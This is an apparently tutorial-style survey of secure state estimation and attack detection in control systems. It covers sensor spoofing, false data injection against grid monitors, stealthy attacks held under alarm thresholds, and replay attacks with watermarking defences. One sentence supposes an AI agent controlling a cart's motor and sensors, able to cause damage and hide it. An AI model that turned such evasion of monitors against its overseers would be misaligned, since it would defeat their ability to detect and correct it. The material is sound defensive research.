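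If a group of sensors is contradictory, at most p − 2s + 1 of them are enough to show it. Any p − 2s sensors that agree determine a single state, so if the whole group disagrees, at least one other sensor in it doesn't fit that state. With p = 20 sensors and up to s = 5 attacked, 11 sensors are enough to show a contradiction, which rules out 126 of the 15,504 possible groups of 15 unattacked sensors. If the plant is also 3s-sparse observable, the estimator can treat any p − 2s sensors that agree as unattacked and search only the other 2s for attacks.

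In simulations, which included a plant with 60 sensors and 25 state variables, small contradictions reduced the number of proposals by a factor of 50 on average. Adding the rule about agreeing sensors raised the factor to 75. The proofs don't guarantee reductions this large. For 20 sensors and up to 5 attacks, the upper bound on the number of proposals with small contradictions is 167,960, which is more than the 21,700 possible sets of attacked sensors.

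Shoukry and colleagues also report that their estimator ran about ten times faster than alternative methods in tests with up to 150 sensors or 150 state variables. Adding sensors slowed it, but adding state variables hardly did. A commercial optimisation program handled large numbers of sensors better, but its formulation requires an upper bound on the size of any possible attack, which the estimator has no way to obtain. The relaxed method was slower in every test and sometimes returned a wrong state. The tests are better evidence about speed than about security, because the simulated attacker controlled half the sensors, and no method can guarantee the right answer in that case.

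Their last test used a model of a vehicle much like the cart, with one satellite position sensor and two wheel sensors for velocity. The vehicle drove a square path while the attacker falsified one wheel sensor at a time with random noise, a jump followed by a steady drift, or a replay of old readings. The estimator tracked the vehicle and identified the false sensor. But the vehicle has only one position sensor, so it fails the 2s condition even for one attacked sensor, and the estimator couldn't have detected a constant offset in the position readings.

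### Why no known method is fast on every plant

Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* that finding the smallest set of false sensors is NP-hard. A method that always solved this problem in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would also give polynomial-time solutions to a huge class of other problems. Nobody has found such solutions for these problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exist.

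The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard, which is to find the solution e with the fewest nonzero entries to a system of equations Fe = b that has more unknowns than equations. Mao and colleagues turn this into an estimation problem about a plant whose state never changes, so that A is the identity matrix. They choose C so that the possible honest readings Cx are exactly the vectors that F maps to zero, and they take any Y with FY = b as the received readings. If Y = Cx + e, multiplying by F removes Cx and leaves Fe = b. An estimator that finds the smallest set of false sensors therefore also finds the solution with the fewest nonzero entries.

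Checking in advance how many attacks a plant tolerates is hard in a similar way. An engineer can give a short proof that a plant is not 2s-sparse observable by naming 2s sensors whose removal leaves the state undetermined, but no comparably short proof is known for showing that a plant is 2s-sparse observable.

### Voting on one eigenvalue at a time

A plant whose state never changes is an extreme case, because every nonzero state is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Mao and colleagues show that for many other plants, the estimator can skip the search.

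The method depends on which sensors observe which eigenvalues. A sensor observes an eigenvalue λ if it responds to every eigenvector with that eigenvalue. Equivalently, stacking A − λI on top of the sensor's row of C gives a matrix of rank n. That sensor's readings alone are then enough to compute the part of the state that belongs to λ.

A single sensor can determine the whole state because each eigenvalue leaves its own pattern in the readings. Take a plant with two state variables, one that stays constant and one that doubles every second, and a sensor that measures their sum. If the sensor reads 3, 5, 9 in successive seconds, the constant variable must be 1 and the other must have been 2, 4, 8.

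Now suppose that at least 2s + 1 sensors observe λ. Each provides its own version of the part of the state that belongs to λ. At least s + 1 of these sensors are not spoofed and give the same version, while at most s can give any other, so a majority vote picks the right one. The estimator repeats the vote for each eigenvalue and adds up the parts. The number of steps needed to split the readings grows roughly as pn³, and the votes add little.

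The cart's only eigenvalue is 1, so its entire state belongs to that eigenvalue. Position sensors observe it, but velocity sensors don't. If 20 of 41 position sensors give false readings, an exhaustive search might have to check 269 billion groups of sensors. The vote needs only 41 small calculations, one for each sensor's version of the position and velocity.

A plant can tolerate s attacks without having 2s + 1 sensors that observe each eigenvalue. An example from Mao and colleagues has two state variables with the same eigenvalue and three sensors on each. We can picture it as two parked carts on separate tracks, each with three position sensors. If we remove any two sensors, each cart still has at least one, so the plant tolerates one attack. Yet no sensor observes the eigenvalue, because each sensor can't detect a change in the other cart's position.

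This gap disappears when the eigenvectors for each eigenvalue are all multiples of a single vector (geometric multiplicity 1). A group of sensors then responds to an eigenvector only if some individual sensor in the group does. Having 2s + 1 sensors that observe each eigenvalue is then equivalent to 2s-sparse observability, so the estimator can recover the state in polynomial time whenever the plant tolerates s attacks. The cart meets this condition because it has only one eigenvector up to scaling.

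Mao and colleagues conjecture that no polynomial-time method handles all the remaining plants, but some of them are still easy. With the two parked carts, for example, the estimator can hold a separate vote for each cart. Splitting the state by eigenvalue can also shrink the problem, because the estimator then needs to search only for the parts it can't vote on.

A plant with randomly chosen dynamics almost surely has n different eigenvalues, so the hard cases are exceptions. But engineers build them, for instance whenever they install several identical units side by side. Voting also relies on each sensor's reconstruction, which may be poor if the sensor responds only weakly to part of the state, like the velocity sensor that picks up a thousandth of the cart's position.

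### Estimating as the readings arrive

The methods so far work on a finished record, while a controller needs a fresh estimate at every step. A recursive observer stores only its latest estimate x̂(t) and updates it with each new set of readings. When the input is zero, the update is

x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + L(y(t) − Cx̂(t)).

The first term moves the estimate forward according to the model, and the second corrects it using the residuals. The matrix L determines how much each sensor's residual changes the estimate. The Kalman filter is the observer whose L gives the smallest average squared error in the long run, provided that the noise statistics are known and nobody is falsifying the readings.

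An attacker who controls one sensor can push such an observer's estimate to any value. If at most s of the p sensors are attacked, the estimator can guard against this by running a separate observer for each group of p − s sensors, but with 20 sensors and up to 5 attacks it would need 15,504 observers. Chong and colleagues combined these into a single observer. According to Shoukry and colleagues, the estimator must still search through a number of outputs that grows combinatorially.

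The event-triggered observer of Shoukry and Tabuada keeps one running estimate of both the state and the attack, and allows only a few sensors to count as attacked. This takes much less computation, but Shoukry and colleagues write that the method is guaranteed to be correct only for plants that meet restrictive conditions. The 2s condition ensures that the readings determine the state, but it doesn't ensure that a single observer of this kind will converge to it. The hardness result gives some reason to doubt that any observer that uses little computation could converge quickly on every plant.

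Ballotta and colleagues describe a related method for plants with many unknown inputs, only a few of which act at any moment. A Kalman smoother estimates the states and inputs from the whole record, then a second step shrinks the estimated inputs and sets the smallest to zero, and the two steps repeat. The computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the record. The same equations cover false readings if the unknown inputs act on the readings instead of the plant. However, a smoother uses later readings to improve earlier estimates, so it is more useful for reconstructing what happened than for steering a plant in real time.

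### What noise changes

Noise makes even uncompromised sensors disagree slightly, so the estimator has to accept groups of sensors whose residuals are small rather than zero. An attacker can exploit that tolerance, and exact recovery is no longer possible.

Suppose the cart stands still and its three position sensors are accurate to within 1 centimetre. The estimator accepts a pair of sensors if some position lies within 1 centimetre of both readings, and it returns such a position. Every pair includes at least one honest sensor, whose reading is within 1 centimetre of the truth, so the estimate can't be off by more than 2 centimetres. If the attacker adds 5 metres to one sensor's reading, the estimator will reject every pair that includes that sensor. The attacker does better by adding 2 or 3 centimetres, which the estimator may accept, but the 2-centimetre limit on the error still holds.

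Shoukry and colleagues prove that when noise has a known maximum, their satisfiability-based estimator has an error bound much like the one Lee and colleagues proved for theirs. The bound holds for any 2s-sparse observable plant.

Noise drawn from a bell curve has no maximum, so a single large residual doesn't prove that a sensor has been spoofed. In *Secure State Estimation*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) run a Kalman filter on each group of p − s sensors. They accept a group if its squared residuals, averaged over a long window, are no larger than noise alone would produce.

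The reason this works is easiest to see with a single state variable. The residual of an honest sensor is r = c(x − x̂) + v, where c is the sensor's entry in C, x − x̂ is the estimation error and v is the sensor's noise, with variance σ². Averaged over a long window,

mean of r² ≈ c² × (mean squared estimation error) + σ².

The product of the error and the noise averages to zero, because the attacker can't know the noise before it occurs. So if the average squared residual is no larger than it would be without an attack, the estimation error can't be much larger either. Every group of p − s sensors contains at least one honest sensor, and one is enough for this argument when there is a single state variable.

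Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, extend the method to any number of state variables. If the plant is 2s-sparse observable and the window is long enough, then with a probability as close to 1 as desired,

mean of ‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖² over the window ≤ P_worst + ε.

Here ε is a margin that can be as small as the engineer likes. P_worst is the expected squared error of a Kalman filter that uses p − s unattacked sensors, for whichever group of that size gives the largest error.

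They also prove that no estimator can guarantee a smaller error than P_worst. The attacker can make all the captured sensors read zero, so that they carry no information about the plant. Even an estimator given the identities of these sensors could use only the other p − s, and the attacker can capture the sensors that leave the least informative group. In this worst case, not knowing which sensors are false adds almost nothing to the long-run error. It does require more redundancy, because an estimator told which sensors are false would need the plant to be only s-sparse observable.

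The guarantee covers only the average over the window and doesn't establish how long the window must be. With 10,000 readings and a margin of 0.01 square metres, a single error of 10 metres would fit within the margin, which could be enough to send the cart off the end of its track. The estimator also can't test a group until the window is over, so a controller that acts before then has to rely on a group that passed earlier. A captured sensor in that group may have begun to give false readings since.

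Mishra and colleagues simulated a plant with 20 state variables and five sensors, two of them attacked, and ran a Kalman filter for each of the ten groups of three sensors. Only the filter using the three unattacked sensors passed the test. They also adapted the satisfiability solver to this setting. With 15 sensors, five of them attacked, it found an acceptable group about ten times faster than exhaustive search did. That comparison covers only the search, which began after the estimator had run the Kalman filters for all 3,003 groups.

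## When does a physical model reveal that a reading is false?

An estimator that can't recover the true state may still raise an alarm, so that somebody can stop the plant and inspect the sensors. Pasqualetti and colleagues call a program that does this a monitor. Most monitors raise the alarm when the residuals are too large. An attacker escapes detection by choosing false readings that fit the model as well as genuine ones would. How hard this is depends on how much of the model the monitor uses.

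### Comparing readings from a single moment

A static monitor checks whether some state of the plant would produce all the current readings. It uses the matrix C, which describes what each sensor measures, but it doesn't use earlier readings or the matrix A, which describes how the plant moves.

On the cart with two position sensors and one velocity sensor, a static monitor, which checks the readings at a single moment, can only check that the two position readings agree. An attacker who controls only the velocity sensor can report any velocity, because every combination of position and velocity is a possible state. If the attacker controls both position sensors instead, they can make both readings jump from 3 metres to 40 in one second without being detected. In general, a static monitor can miss an attack on k sensors if some state makes exactly k sensors give a nonzero reading. The smallest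 such k for this cart is 1, since a cart moving through position zero gives a nonzero reading only on the velocity sensor.

Power companies nevertheless relied on static monitors for many years. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2011) gives several reasons. The links from the meters to the control centres were too slow for continuous measurements, and engineers struggled to get an accurate model of the grid's motion and thought the dynamic problem was much harder.

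Liu and colleagues showed how an attacker can exploit this. In the linear approximation that they study, the state consists mostly of voltage angles. The control centre computes the least-squares estimate x̂ from the readings y and raises the alarm if the size of y − Cx̂ exceeds a threshold. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by z, and adds Cz to the readings. The estimate then becomes x̂ + z, and the new residual is

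(y + Cz) − C(x̂ + z) = y − Cx̂.

This is the residual the control centre would have seen without the attack, so if the unaltered readings would have passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large z is. Liu and colleagues call this a false data injection attack. Power engineers had already developed methods for handling several bad readings that are consistent with each other, but those methods used the same test to decide whether anything was wrong.

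The attacker has to falsify only the meters at which Cz isn't zero. With p meters and n state variables, controlling any p − n + 1 of the meters is enough. The attacker needs a nonzero z that leaves the other n − 1 readings unchanged, which means solving n − 1 homogeneous linear equations in n unknowns, and these always have a nonzero solution. Real grids are much easier to attack, because each meter depends on only a few nearby state variables. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 1,122 meters and 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads meet. To put a chosen error into one chosen state variable, the attacker needed only 10 meters in most cases. When any error would do, a simple search on an ordinary PC took about 110 milliseconds to find an attack on no more than four meters.

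The attacker also needs to know the grid's current configuration. This changes with maintenance and outages, and is normally available only inside control centres. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. Liu and colleagues add that the linear approximation is less accurate for large grids, and that experienced operators might notice something odd. Their result proves that the residual test can't detect these attacks, but it isn't evidence that the attacks are easy to carry out.

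### Using the laws of motion

A dynamic monitor also uses A and checks the whole series of readings. If the cart's position sensors read 0, 1, 2 while the velocity sensor reads 2, 2, 2, the monitor raises the alarm, because a cart moving at 2 metres per second would have covered 4 metres. It also detects the jump from 3 metres to 40.

But suppose the cart starts at 0 metres with a velocity of 1, and an attacker adds 5 metres to both position readings throughout. Both position sensors read 5, 6, 7 and the velocity sensor reads 1, 1, 1. An unattacked cart that started at 5 metres would give the same readings, so no monitor can detect the attack, however long it runs.

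Pasqualetti and colleagues characterise all such attacks by subtracting one explanation from the other. If an attacked plant starting in x₁ gives the same readings as an unattacked plant starting in x₂, then by linearity the same attack on a plant starting in x₁ − x₂ gives readings of zero throughout. In the example, x₁ − x₂ is a cart standing still at −5 metres, and adding 5 metres to both position readings makes all three sensors read zero. Control engineers call motions that keep every reading at zero the system's zero dynamics. A dynamic monitor misses an attack exactly when the attack produces only motion of this kind.

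To check whether a given attacker can do this, we look for a number λ, a nonzero state x and a list of attack values g that satisfy

(λI − A)x = B_K g and Cx + D_K g = 0.

Here B_K describes how the attacker can disturb the plant's motion, and D_K describes which sensors the attacker can falsify. The hidden state x and the attack g grow or shrink by the factor λ at each step. If the attacker can only falsify sensors, B_K is zero, so x must be an eigenvector of A. The attacker must then cancel the effect of x at every sensor that responds to it. This eigenvector test gives the smallest number of sensors an undetectable attack requires.

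For the cart, λ is 1, so the offset has to stay constant. An attacker who added 5, then 6, then 7 metres to both position readings would trigger an alarm, because the reported positions would imply a velocity of 2 metres per second while the velocity sensor read 1. Because of the laws of motion, an attacker on this cart has to spoof two sensors instead of one to go undetected, and can choose only the size of the offset.

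The equations also cover attackers who interfere with the plant, for instance by pushing the cart. A static monitor misses every attack that only interferes with the plant, because the readings at each moment fit the plant's true state. A dynamic monitor can detect that the cart's motion no longer matches what A predicts.

### From detecting an attack to identifying it

An estimator needs as much redundancy to correct attacks on s sensors as to detect attacks on 2s sensors. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove a similar rule for identifying attacked components, which may be state variables as well as sensors. An attack on some set of s components can go unidentified exactly when an attack on some set of at most 2s components can go undetected.

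The proof again subtracts one explanation of the readings from another, and the difference is an undetectable attack on at most 2s components. On the cart with two position sensors, an attack on both can go undetected, so an attack on one can go unidentified.

Checking a plant takes more computation if an attacker can target state variables as well as sensors. With 10 state variables, 35 sensors and up to five attacked components, a direct check has to go through about 3.2 billion sets of ten components.

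### A power grid and a water network

Pasqualetti and colleagues compare the two kinds of monitor on a standard grid with 14 buses. The meters measure the power entering at every bus, the power flowing along every line, and the angle of one generator's rotor. The attacker can falsify any reading except the rotor angle. Falsifying four meters is enough to escape a static monitor, but a dynamic monitor can detect any attack on the meters, even one that falsifies every reading except the rotor angle.

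This works because the rotor angle, measured over time, is enough to determine the state of the whole grid. The monitor can then compute what each other meter should read and subtract that from its actual reading. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on one trusted sensor, which the grid's operator would have to protect by other means.

The other grid example has three generators and six buses. The monitor measures the angle and frequency of the first generator, while an attacker disturbs two buses elsewhere. Both disturbances can reach the first generator only through a single bus, where the attacker can make them cancel. In the simulation, the second and third generators became unstable while the first showed no deviation. Such an attack would be possible for any values of the grid's physical parameters, because it depends on how the parts are connected.

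The water network has two reservoirs, three tanks, two pumps, 96 junctions and 119 pipes, with seven pressure sensors. An attacker who wants to steal water from one of the reservoirs falsifies the pressure sensor there to hide the falling level, and adjusts a pump to make up for the lost pressure. The rest of the network then behaves normally, so the other six sensors show nothing unusual. The attacker needs to know how the reservoir's pressure affects the junction at the pump, but doesn't need to know the rest of the network or its initial state.

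Extra pressure sensors elsewhere in the network wouldn't expose the theft, however many the operator installed. But a flow sensor between the reservoir and the pump would force the attacker to falsify its reading too.

### Knowing where the plant started

The constant offset on the cart goes undetected because the monitor isn't given the cart's starting position. Chen, Kar and Moura (2015), in *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information*, assume that the monitor has some information about the initial state from a source the attacker can't alter. An attack then stays undetectable only if the true initial state and the false one agree on all of that information.

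One of their examples is a remotely controlled vehicle whose state, like the cart's, consists of position and velocity. The monitor can use the fact that the vehicle was standing still before it was switched on, but it has no information about where the vehicle was. Knowing that the cart started at rest would not help against the 5-metre offset, because both explanations give the same initial velocity.

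Partial knowledge of the initial state can be enough to reveal an attack if it covers the right variable. Chen and colleagues simulated a remotely piloted aircraft with four state variables and three sensors. The attacker controlled both actuators and two of the sensors, and used an attack that is undetectable without knowledge of the initial state. A monitor without that knowledge never raised the alarm. An otherwise identical monitor that knew the initial horizontal velocity raised it at time step 3.

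If the monitor knows the whole initial state, an attack is undetectable only if it leaves every reading as it would have been without the attack. An attacker who can only falsify sensors therefore can't avoid detection, since any falsification changes a reading, but one who also controls actuators may be able to.

In the six-bus grid, Pasqualetti and colleagues replace the frequency sensor at the first generator with one that measures the voltage angle at the sixth bus. If the monitor knows the initial state, the attacker no longer has any undetectable attacks. If it doesn't, some remain, but their values of λ mean that they must die out over time.

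An attacker who arrives late faces a similar difficulty. After a period of accurate readings, the monitor has computed the cart's state, so a sudden offset of 5 metres looks like an impossible jump. Without noise, an attacker limited to the cart's sensors would therefore have to spoof them from the first reading to avoid detection.

### Hiding below the threshold

Noise gives the late attacker another way to avoid detection, because the monitor has to tolerate small residuals. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that an attack that is undetectable without noise remains undetectable with it, and that noise can also hide attacks that would otherwise be detected. Liu and colleagues extend their attack on power grids to use the measurement errors that the residual test tolerates, which lets an attacker inject errors even when the false readings can't exactly match any state.

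The threshold determines how far a spoofed reading can differ from the model's prediction without causing an alarm. If the noise follows a bell curve of known width, an engineer can compute how often genuine readings will cause false alarms at any given threshold. Suppose a position sensor's residuals have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the monitor raises an alarm when a residual exceeds 3 centimetres in either direction. Genuine readings then cause a false alarm about once in 370 readings, or roughly every six minutes at one reading per second. Lowering the threshold to 1 centimetre would restrict the attacker more, but nearly one genuine reading in three would cause an alarm.

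Now suppose that the cart is parked at 0 and the estimator knows that it is standing still, so that only its position is uncertain. There is one position sensor, and the estimator corrects its estimate by a tenth of the residual at each step:

x̂(t+1) = x̂(t) + 0.1 r(t), where r(t) = y(t) − x̂(t).

The attacker computes the current estimate and always reports a position 3 centimetres above it. The residual is therefore 3 centimetres each time, which never exceeds the threshold. The estimate moves by 0.3 centimetres per step, so after 100 steps it is 30 centimetres from the truth. The error keeps growing because the attacker raises the reading as the estimate rises. A fixed sensor error of 3 centimetres would have done far less harm, because the estimate would have approached the false reading and stopped there.

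Sui, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks*, distinguish strictly stealthy attacks, which leave the residual unchanged, from stealthy attacks, which change it by a limited amount. They call a plant vulnerable if a stealthy attack can make the estimation error grow without limit. By their definitions, the parked cart is vulnerable, even though no strictly stealthy attack on its sensor is possible once the estimator is running. Lowering the threshold doesn't remove the vulnerability. An attacker who holds the residual at 0.3 centimetres instead of 3 can still move the estimate by 30 centimetres, but needs 1,000 steps to do so.

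A second position sensor that the attacker didn't control would stop the drift, because its residual would grow as the estimate moved away from the true position and eventually cause an alarm. On this cart, the attacker can increase the error without limit only by controlling every position sensor. A constant offset also requires this when there is no noise.

### Adding up the residuals

The attack on the parked cart has an obvious weakness. Noise moves the residual up and down and rarely pushes it as far as 3 centimetres, but the attacker holds it there for 100 readings in a row. A test that checks each residual separately, which engineers call a stateless test, can't detect that run. A stateful test keeps track of past residuals.

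One widely used stateful test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The monitor keeps a running total S, which starts at zero, and updates it with each residual:

S(t+1) = max(0, S(t) + |r(t)| − b).

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. The engineer sets the constant b slightly above the average size of a residual without spoofing, so that S keeps falling back towards zero when there is only noise. With a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the average size is about 0.8, so b = 1 is reasonable. This example uses τ = 5.

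An attacker who holds the residual at 3 now adds 2 to the total each time, so the total reaches 6 at the third reading and the monitor raises the alarm. To stay undetected for 100 steps, the attacker must keep the sum of the residuals at or below τ + 100b, which is 105. The attacker can reach 105 by starting with a residual of 6, which takes the total to its limit of 5, and then holding the residual at 1. The estimate then moves by a tenth of 105, or 10.5 centimetres, instead of 30.

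The CUSUM test cuts the damage by about two thirds in this example, but it doesn't stop the drift. After 1,000 steps the estimate could be off by 100.5 centimetres. These numbers also depend on the chosen thresholds. Stricter thresholds limit the attacker more tightly but cause more false alarms, so a fair comparison between two tests has to use the same false alarm rate for both.

### Trying it on a water treatment plant

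In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) made this comparison on a real, room-sized water treatment plant with six stages, each run by its own controller. The network protocol between the controllers and the field devices had no authentication, so a malicious device inserted into the network could change sensor readings and commands in transit.

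One stage controls the acidity of the water. A pump adds hydrochloric acid when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. If the pH drops below 5, the acid damages the plant's filter membranes, pipes and sensor probes. Urbina and colleagues first tried two simple attacks against a stateless and a stateful test, each set to a false-alarm probability of 0.01. When they falsified the sensor to show a high pH, so that the pump kept running, both tests detected it. When they kept the pump running while its reported status was off, only the stateful test detected the attack.

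Urbina and colleagues point out that such results show little about how a monitor would perform against a capable attacker, who would learn how it works and adapt. Their second attacker knows the model, the test and the threshold, and always stays just below the alarm threshold. The detection rate against this attacker is zero by definition, so it can't be used to compare monitors. Urbina and colleagues instead measure how far an undetected attacker can push the plant per unit of time, and plot this against the average time between false alarms. Against a CUSUM test, their attacker makes one large deviation and then a constant one of size b, as on the parked cart.

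A better model slowed the pH attack. Against a linear model of the process, the attacker could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes. Against the best nonlinear model, it took more than five. None of the models tested could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely.

A good model of a water tank was easy to find, because the level changes by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's area. The controller closes the inlet when the level sensor reads 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. The attacker reports a level that rises more slowly than the real one, and succeeds if the gap between the two reaches 0.3 metres before the reported level reaches 0.8.

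Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. With the stateless test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. With the stateful test, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented a spill.

This is good evidence that a stateful test limits a careful attacker better than a stateless one, at least when the physics is simple and well known. The false-alarm figure is less certain because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, which at one alarm every 170 minutes is about three alarms. The result mattered because the vast majority of the earlier work that Urbina and colleagues surveyed used stateless tests.

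### How much damage fits below the alarm

Later researchers have tried to compute the worst undetected attack instead of searching for it by experiment. Anand and colleagues organise this work around two quantities, impact and resources. The impact of an attack is the greatest loss of performance an attacker can cause while keeping the alarm statistic at or below its threshold. The resources are the fewest components the attacker must corrupt to stay below that threshold. They use this number as a rough guide to how likely an attack is.

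The resources an attacker needs can vary a lot within one plant. In a model of a 14-bus grid, an attacker who tampers with a generator must also corrupt other actuators to keep the residual at zero. The number ranges from two for one generator to six for another, so a defender with a limited budget would do well to start with the generator that requires only two.

An undetected attacker can degrade the plant without limit, and Anand and colleagues stress that the attack itself need not be large. For example, an estimator for an unstable plant can end up with an infinite error.

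Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, compute the largest estimation error at any single moment when an attacker controls every sensor and the disturbances and noise have a known maximum size. If the plant isn't stable on its own, the error can grow without limit, as with the parked cart. If the plant is stable, the error is bounded because the effect of each false correction dies away.

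In one example, a stable plant with two state variables, the error stays below 1.22 in normal operation. The alarm threshold is 1.72, just high enough to rule out false alarms. An attacker who stays below it can raise the bound on the error to 19.37. About 14.4 of this comes from the false readings and the other 5 from ordinary disturbances. The estimator would normally correct for these disturbances, but it can't when none of its readings depends on the plant.

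Stafström and colleagues then add a safety filter, a program that overrides any command that would take the plant out of a set of safe states. The filter works from the estimate, so it needs a margin for the estimation error. With a margin of 1.22, it kept the plant safe in normal operation, but the attacker shifted the estimate and steered the plant into an unsafe state without triggering an alarm. With a margin of 19.37, the plant stayed safe even under attack, but the controller has to keep it much further from its limits all the time.

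An engineer can also make the estimator rely less on its sensors. Cutting the gain on the parked cart from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce the drift over 100 steps from 30 centimetres to 3, but the estimator would respond only a tenth as strongly to genuine readings. Stafström and colleagues found the same trade-off on 100 randomly generated stable plants. Compared with a Kalman filter, their estimators narrowed the gap between the error bounds with and without an attack, but usually raised the bound without one.

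In simulations of 1,000 random stable plants, Stafström and colleagues could often lower the threshold by a quarter without adding many false alarms, because the worst combination of disturbances hardly ever occurs. In the example with two state variables, lowering the threshold by that much would reduce the bound under attack from 19.37 to about 15.8. Even a threshold close to zero would leave a bound of about 5, four times the normal one, because the attacker would still withhold the true readings.

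## What if the attacker controls the actuators as well as the sensors?

An attacker who can push the cart as well as falsify its readings can cause damage and hide it. An AI agent that drives the cart's motor and can disturb its sensors would be in the same position. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies attackers by how well they know the plant, which signals they can read and which they can alter. An attacker who can read and alter signals can still do a lot of damage without knowing anything about the plant.

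### Playing back old readings

In a replay attack, the attacker records the sensors while the plant runs normally, then feeds the recording to the controller while disturbing the plant. The Stuxnet worm used this method. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compares the attack to intruders recording a security video and playing it back during a break-in.

Suppose a controller holds the cart at 3 metres, and small disturbances make the readings vary by a centimetre or so. The attacker records ten minutes of readings, then plays them back while pushing the cart off the end of its track. The recording consists of genuine readings, so it has the same statistics as they do.

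Replaying recorded sensor readings may still cause an alarm at first, because the estimator's current estimate won't match the start of the recording. Let Δ be the difference between the current estimate and the estimate at the same point in the recording. If the controller applies the input u = Kx̂ and the estimator corrects itself with the gain L, each replayed reading multiplies Δ by the matrix A + BK − LC. In many plants, Δ then decays toward zero, and the residuals converge to those from the recording.

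*Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey by Liu, Mo and Johansson, gives the corresponding result for a Kalman filter. If the differences shrink to zero, the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate, so the detector is no better than chance. If they grow, the detection rate rises to one, and the plant needs no further protection against replay.

### A secret signal in the input

In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defence now called physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to the control input. Genuine sensor readings should contain the plant's response to this signal, while recorded readings that an attacker replays contain the response to an older one.

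Suppose the controller is trying to keep the cart still. It has an exact velocity sensor, and each second it pushes just hard enough to halve the measured velocity. Random disturbances w change the velocity by about 1 centimetre per second each time, so their variance σ_w² is 1. The controller also adds a secret random push e with variance σ_e². Without an attack, the residual is simply w. During a replay, the readings contain the old disturbance w′ and the old secret push e′, while the controller's prediction contains the new push e. The residual is then w′ + e′ − e, and its variance is

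σ_w² + 2σ_e².

The secret pushes also disturb the cart. Its mean squared velocity becomes

(σ_w² + σ_e²) / (1 − 0.5²),

so a watermark with a variance of 0.1 makes control 10% worse by this measure and raises the variance of the replayed residuals by 20%. That is a small difference to find in noisy data. A detector that adds up squared residuals, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would detect the replay about 17% of the time from 100 readings and 96% of the time from 1,000. A watermark as strong as the disturbances would give a detection rate of about 90% from only 20 readings, but it would double the mean squared velocity.

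The same trade-off holds for linear plants in general. Liu, Mo and Johansson give formulas in which both the extra control cost and the average rise in the squared residuals are proportional to the watermark's variance. An engineer can therefore choose an acceptable control cost and compute the watermark that is easiest to detect at that level. If the watermark is independent from one step to the next, at least one optimal design uses a single random number at each step and sends it to all the actuators in fixed proportions.

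Most watermark designs assume that the engineer knows the plant's parameters. The survey describes one that learns them during operation, provided that nobody attacks the plant while it is learning. It was simulated on a stable plant with five state variables, with the watermark's added control cost limited to 10% of the optimal control cost. The detection statistic rose clearly once the attacker began replaying 100 recorded readings. The survey shows only one run, which is not enough to establish a detection rate.

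Other designs try to worsen control less. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) feeds back an earlier state estimate after a random delay, instead of adding independent noise. In its example, detection and control performance are comparable to those of the usual watermark, and possibly better. Ferrari and Teixeira, whose work the survey also covers, leave the control input unchanged and instead pass each sensor's readings through a secret filter before transmission, then reverse the filter at the controller. When the filter's settings change, the controller decodes an old recording wrongly. This method doesn't worsen control, but it protects only the link between the sensor and the controller, as a cryptographic signature does, and not the sensor itself.

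### When every sensor is false

An attacker who knows the plant can fake its readings without recording or measuring real ones. In *Dynamic Watermarking*, Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016) point out that an attacker who controls the sensors and knows the control law can compute every input the controller will apply. The attacker can then simulate the plant, add random noise with the right statistics and report the result. No test on the readings can distinguish this simulation from a real plant. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues likewise find that detectors that only observe can be ineffective against attackers who know the model and have access to some of the input and output channels.

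Satchidanandan and Kumar show that a watermark greatly restricts such an attacker, even one who controls every sensor, as long as the actuators are honest and the watermark stays secret. For a plant with one state variable, x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t+1), they use two tests on the reported values z. The input is u = g + e, where g is what the control law prescribes. Over a long record:

- The average of (z(t+1) − az(t) − bg(t) − be(t))² must equal σ_w².
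- The average of (z(t+1) − az(t) − bg(t))² must equal b²σ_e² + σ_w².

In the cart velocity example, with a = b = 1 and both variances equal to 1, honest readings give averages of 1 and 2. If the attacker simulates the cart with noise of variance 1, the averages are 2 and 1, because the simulation doesn't contain the secret pushes. If the attacker raises the simulated noise to a variance of 2 to pass the second test, the first average becomes 3.

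The proof that nothing else works is short. Let v be the amount by which the attacker distorts the disturbance w that the controller computes from the readings, and write ⟨ ⟩ for a long-run average. For b = 1, the first test requires

⟨(v + w)²⟩ = σ_w², so ⟨v²⟩ + 2⟨vw⟩ = 0.

Together with this, the second test requires ⟨ve⟩ = 0. But even an attacker who watches the real cart sees only the sum e + w, and can't tell how much of it was the secret push. The best guess at w is β(e + w), where β = σ_w²/(σ_e² + σ_w²). Since v can depend on w only through this sum,

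⟨vw⟩ = β(⟨ve⟩ + ⟨vw⟩) = β⟨vw⟩.

Because β is less than 1, ⟨vw⟩ must be zero, and then ⟨v²⟩ is zero too. An attacker who passes both tests can therefore add only distortions with zero average power.

This result concerns detection, not recovery, so it doesn't overturn the one-half limit. An alarm indicates that the readings are false, but the controller still has no true ones to use instead. Satchidanandan and Kumar propose disconnecting the false sensors, which is safe if the plant is stable on its own.

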